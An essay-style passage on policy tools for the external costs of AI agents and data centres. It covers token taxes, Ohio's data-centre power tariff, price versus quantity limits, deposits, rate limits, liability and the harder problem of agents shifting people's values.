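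At the federal level, Faivre and Cen list only proposals, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-off tax on large AI companies that would put shares in a public fund. Outside the United States, many consumers already pay ordinary sales taxes on digital services. These taxes raise revenue from AI subscriptions but apply equally to harmless and harmful use.

### Ohio's charge for reserved power

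AEP Ohio, an electricity company that serves the Columbus area, has to build power lines before a large data centre opens. If the data centre then uses less power than planned, other customers may have to cover the cost. In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission ordered a special tariff to protect those customers (PUCO, 2025).

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* now requires new large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have contracted for, even if they use less. Vorys, a law firm, reports that the previous minimum was 65%. Once fully open, a data centre that reserved 100 megawatts but used only 50 would pay for 85, up from 65. The contract lasts up to 12 years, with up to four years for the data centre to build up its demand and then eight more.

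The tariff seems to have discouraged companies from reserving power they might not need. AEP Ohio's forecast of demand from very large customers fell from 30 gigawatts to 13 with the tariff, according to Utility Dive. But the tariff gives data centres little reason to save electricity, since using less than 85% of the power they reserved doesn't reduce the minimum charge. A tax like Virginia's gives them a reason to save because it is charged on the power they use, but it doesn't discourage them from reserving too much.

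Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the tariff. *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), by the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's official advocate for households, argues that the companies' alternative would have moved more of the cost onto residential bills. Other critics think the tariff itself could raise bills. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) objects that the commission offered no analysis of the danger to other customers, and cites the association's own expert, who warned of several billion dollars in new costs.

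The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains in *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts Drive Electric Price* (2026) that AEP Ohio uses the tariff to justify higher load forecasts for each data centre, and that high forecasts push up power prices. AEP Ohio replies that the tariff makes its forecasts more accurate. In March 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court was preparing to consider whether the tariff discriminates against data centres, according to The Buckeye Institute's *Data Center Tariff Undermines Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026).

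### Higher bills and real costs

AEP Ohio's rates rose by about $27 a month for the average customer in June 2025, a month before the order, according to Axios' *How data centers impact Ohio's electricity prices* (2025). Faivre and Cen use the increase as an example of the costs that data centres put on their neighbours. But the tariff mainly concerns power lines, and most of the increase probably came from the price of keeping power stations available.

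PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and many other states, sets that price by auction. AEP Energy's *Capacity Education* (2025) shows that it rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day to $269.62. A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $22 more a month at the new price, which is most of the $27.

Much of this is a price effect. A power station that was willing to stay available for $29 per megawatt per day now receives about $241 more, so its owner gains what customers lose. Some of the money pays for new power stations, which use real resources, but data centres pay the higher price too. The increase can still be very hard on poor households, and governments may have good reason to help with their bills, but that doesn't mean data centres use too much power.

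Some of the effects are real external costs. If other customers pay for power lines to a data centre that never opens, the steel and labour are wasted. Shortages also raise everyone's risk of power cuts. In a later auction the price reached $325, and PJM still fell short of its target for spare capacity, according to WYSU's *Ohioans to continue to see high electric bills based on latest auction* (2026). Pollution from the extra generation is an external cost wherever no tax covers it.

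Even the effect on electricity prices varies. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) uses a model of American power markets to estimate that data centres have raised wholesale prices by 2–6% on average, and by much more near large clusters. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), by EPRI, the power industry's research institute, finds that costs per unit tend to fall as demand grows, because more customers share the fixed costs. It finds no sign of businesses shifting costs onto households. Both can be true, since a region with spare lines and power stations can spread their cost over more customers, while a region already short of capacity has to build more or ration power.

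Data centres run websites, video and much else besides agents, so a charge on their electricity is an even less precise way than a token tax to reduce any harm that agents do.

### Choosing between a price and a limit

A regulator can tax each run and let deployers decide how many to make, or limit the number of runs directly. A regulator with full information could get the same result either way, but in 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the two perform differently when the regulator is unsure how much people gain from an activity.

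His test is whether, as the number of runs grows, the external cost of one more run rises faster than its benefit to deployers falls. If so, a limit is safer, because too many runs would do serious damage. If the benefit falls faster, a charge is safer, because a fixed limit would block valuable runs when demand was high and allow runs of little value when it was low.

Suppose the first run is worth either $8 or $12 to its deployer after the running cost, with equal chances, and each further run is worth one cent less than the one before. The regulator must choose a charge or a limit before learning whether the first run is worth $8 or $12. The better choice depends on which of the two congestion costs used earlier applies. With *N* runs, one more run costs other people *N*/250 dollars in the first case and *N*/50 dollars in the second, so the cost rises by 0.4 cents or 2 cents with each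 run.

| | Cost rises by 0.4 cents per run | Cost rises by 2 cents per run |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of runs, low or high demand | 571 or 857 | 267 or 400 |
| Limit | 714 | 333 |
| **Welfare loss with the limit** | **$143** | **$67** |
| Charge per run | $2.86 | $6.67 |
| Runs that deployers make with the charge | 514 or 914 | 133 or 533 |
| **Welfare loss with the charge** | **$23** | **$267** |

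If *b* is the fall in benefit per run, *d* the rise in external cost per run and *σ*² the variance of the first run's value, the average saving from using a charge instead of a limit is:

*σ*²(*b* − *d*)/(2*b*²)

Here *σ*² is 4 and *b* is 0.01, so the charge saves $120 in the first case and loses $200 in the second.

A charge works well for unwanted email, because each message takes a few seconds to delete no matter how many others there are. When a court is nearly full, each extra case delays many others, so a limit works better. A fee that rose with the length of the queue would work better than a fixed charge or a limit, though people would find it hard to plan around.

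Uncertainty about the external cost strengthens the case for a limit over a charge if that cost tends to be high when deployers gain most, as in the week before a tax deadline. Otherwise, the uncertainty doesn't favour either one.

Under a system of tradable permits, a regulator limits the total use of a resource, and companies buy and sell permits for shares of that total. Bornstein and Bedi propose this for AI computing, mainly to cut emissions and to let efficient smaller companies profit. If each company received permits for 90% of its past use, one that still needed 100% could buy the rest from a company that had cut its use below 90%.

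Existing carbon schemes more often use benchmarks, which give companies permits in proportion to their output, at a rate based on efficient producers. This discourages companies from moving abroad, but output can keep growing. For agents, such permits would reward companies for using less computing per run. That might reduce emissions, but more efficient runs are usually cheaper, and deployers would still have no reason to send plumbers fewer enquiries.

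Tradable permits for requests would limit the queue directly, but they would be wrong for courts and welfare offices because a company that files claims for profit could buy up the permits that poor families need to be heard.

### Fees, deposits and limits at the point of arrival

People who receive requests can often set a more accurate fee for them than a tax office could. A plumber knows that a quotation takes him ten minutes, and he can charge for that time without knowing which model wrote the enquiry or where it ran. Where length matters, the fee should depend on the length of requests as well as their number, or a 4,000-page letter will cost no more to send than a short one.

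A refundable deposit is better when the receiver wants some of the submissions. Before curl ended its bounty, a report with a 1% chance of success earned its sender about $11 on average. A $12 deposit, lost if the report proved worthless, would have made such reports unprofitable. A researcher with an even chance of being right would have lost $6 on average, against an expected reward of about $550.

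Deposits have worked well for bottles. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 95% return rate in Michigan a year after the state introduced them. But somebody has to judge whether a bug report was worthless, which is harder than recognising an empty bottle. Maintainers who kept the lost deposits would have a reason to reject good reports, so it would be better to give the money to someone else. A court or benefits office should also return the deposit to anyone who loses a reasonable case. A claimant with no savings might still be unable to pay it.

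A rate limit doesn't require senders to pay, which makes it more suitable than a fee for public services. If five companies each use agents to file 400 claims in their own name, a limit of two per sender reduces 2,000 claims to ten. If 2,000 residents each file one claim through their own agent, the same limit has no effect. Accepting all of those claims is reasonable if they are valid, but the office will still need more staff.

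Identity checks prevent a sender from getting around the limit with new accounts, which people used to return after curl banned them. An office should count claims by the person they concern, not by who submits them. Otherwise, a charity that helps 200 pensioners would reach the limit after the second one. The checks can also exclude people who lack documents and deter those with good reasons not to give their names. For a public consultation, a trusted body could certify that each participant is a different person without revealing who they are.

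### Liability and the number of runs

How well liability works depends on whether deployers pay for all damage or only for damage caused by carelessness. The legal scholar Steven Shavell explained the difference in 1980. Suppose each run of an agent gains the deployer 30 cents but, even when the deployer is careful, has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 of damage, or 50 cents on average. A careful deployer will keep making these runs, which do more harm than good, if only careless deployers pay, but will stop if it has to pay for all damage.

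If only one in four victims discovers who caused the harm, a deployer that compensates only proven losses pays for a quarter of the harm it causes. Courts could in principle award four times the loss, but that would be hard to justify to a deployer whose only accident was easy to trace.

Compulsory insurance would help where a deployer couldn't pay for a large accident, and insurers could charge more for agents with access to other people's systems. Bornstein and Bedi mention a 2021 proposal to use insurance in this way. They also describe a 2025 proposal to protect AI companies from claims over misuse of their products if the companies met a private body's safety standards. That would encourage companies to meet the standards, but victims would bear more of any damage that the standards failed to prevent.

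### Unknown damage, poorer users and relocation

Faivre and Cen recognise that a government will rarely know the external cost accurately. The error matters less when a tax falls only on harmful uses. In the example with a $2 external cost, a tax of either $1 or $3 on the harmful group still removes three-quarters of the loss, and only a tax above $4 would be worse than none. Telling harmful uses from harmless ones is therefore more important than finding the exact rate.

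Any fee is hardest on people with little money. An office could make the first few requests free, which would cost it little if most people need only one or two. A government could also return the revenue from a tax as equal payments. If a poorer person made 50 runs a month and a richer one made 500, a tax of two cents per run would cost them $1 and $10 respectively. Paying $5.50 back to each would leave the poorer person $4.50 better off, and both would still save two cents by making one run fewer. However, poorer people who use agents more than average would pay more in tax than they got back.

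Data centres can move to avoid a local tax. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that the industry had protected its tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave. Legislators went ahead with the tax partly because other states were considering restrictions. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a 2024 proposal to charge 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly five times Virginia's rate. That would give companies a much stronger reason to move.

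Charging for AI where people use it makes it harder to avoid the charge by relocating. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that the cloud company collect the tax for the country where the tokens are used, wherever the model runs. Relocating does not affect a plumber's fee for quotations, because the work is still at the customer's home.

A charge can also stop runs that help other people. A token tax applies to an agent that finds a real bug in free software as well as to one that reports a made-up bug. Exemptions could fix this, but they give companies something to lobby for, and Faivre and Cen warn that large AI companies are better organised than the people a tax should protect. With a deposit, a free software project can simply refund the money for a good report, or pay a reward on top.

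### Why values are harder to price than queues

A plumber loses the same ten minutes to enquiries whether people admire neighbourliness or independence. He can count the enquiries, and the queue shrinks soon after they stop. When agents change what people value, the effect cannot be counted in this way, does not fade soon after the agents stop, and is a loss or a gain depending on the values used to judge it. The residents of the small town disagreed over whether relying less on their neighbours was a loss or a gain, so they could not agree even on whether to tax agents or subsidise them. A government that set a tax or subsidy would also be deciding which values its citizens ought to hold.

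Putting a price on something can change what people think they owe one another. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. A charge on each errand that an agent does in place of a neighbour could similarly make people feel they had paid for the right not to ask the neighbour.

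Some effects of a change in values can still be priced. If customers come to expect replies at night, for example, a plumber can charge extra for evening enquiries. But deliberate manipulation, such as training an agent to make users lonely and dependent, should be banned rather than taxed. Faivre and Cen make the same argument about privacy and discrimination, where a tax would imply that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

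Most proposals for dealing with gradual, unintended changes are ways to notice them and keep alternatives open. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people retain over culture, the economy and the state. Repeated surveys of people's values could be part of this, especially if a government agreed in advance to hold a public inquiry when the results shifted by more than a set amount. Without such an agreement, officials whose own values had changed might see no reason to investigate.

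A second proposal is to keep a variety of models in use. Sourati and colleagues want developers to build more of the variety among people into their models. A government could also buy agents from several companies for its schools and offices. Buying from several companies may not be enough, because in the thinking-partner experiment, models from three companies moved people's value priorities in the same direction. Buyers would also have to test how the models affect people.

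Public deliberation would let people debate a change before it became hard to reverse. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The same method could help a town decide which services must always have a person available. But a vote records only the values people hold at the time, and following it for decades could be as much of a mistake as ignoring it. Towns would need to repeat the exercise every few years. They would also need to keep enough staff who can do the work without agents, so that residents have a real choice.
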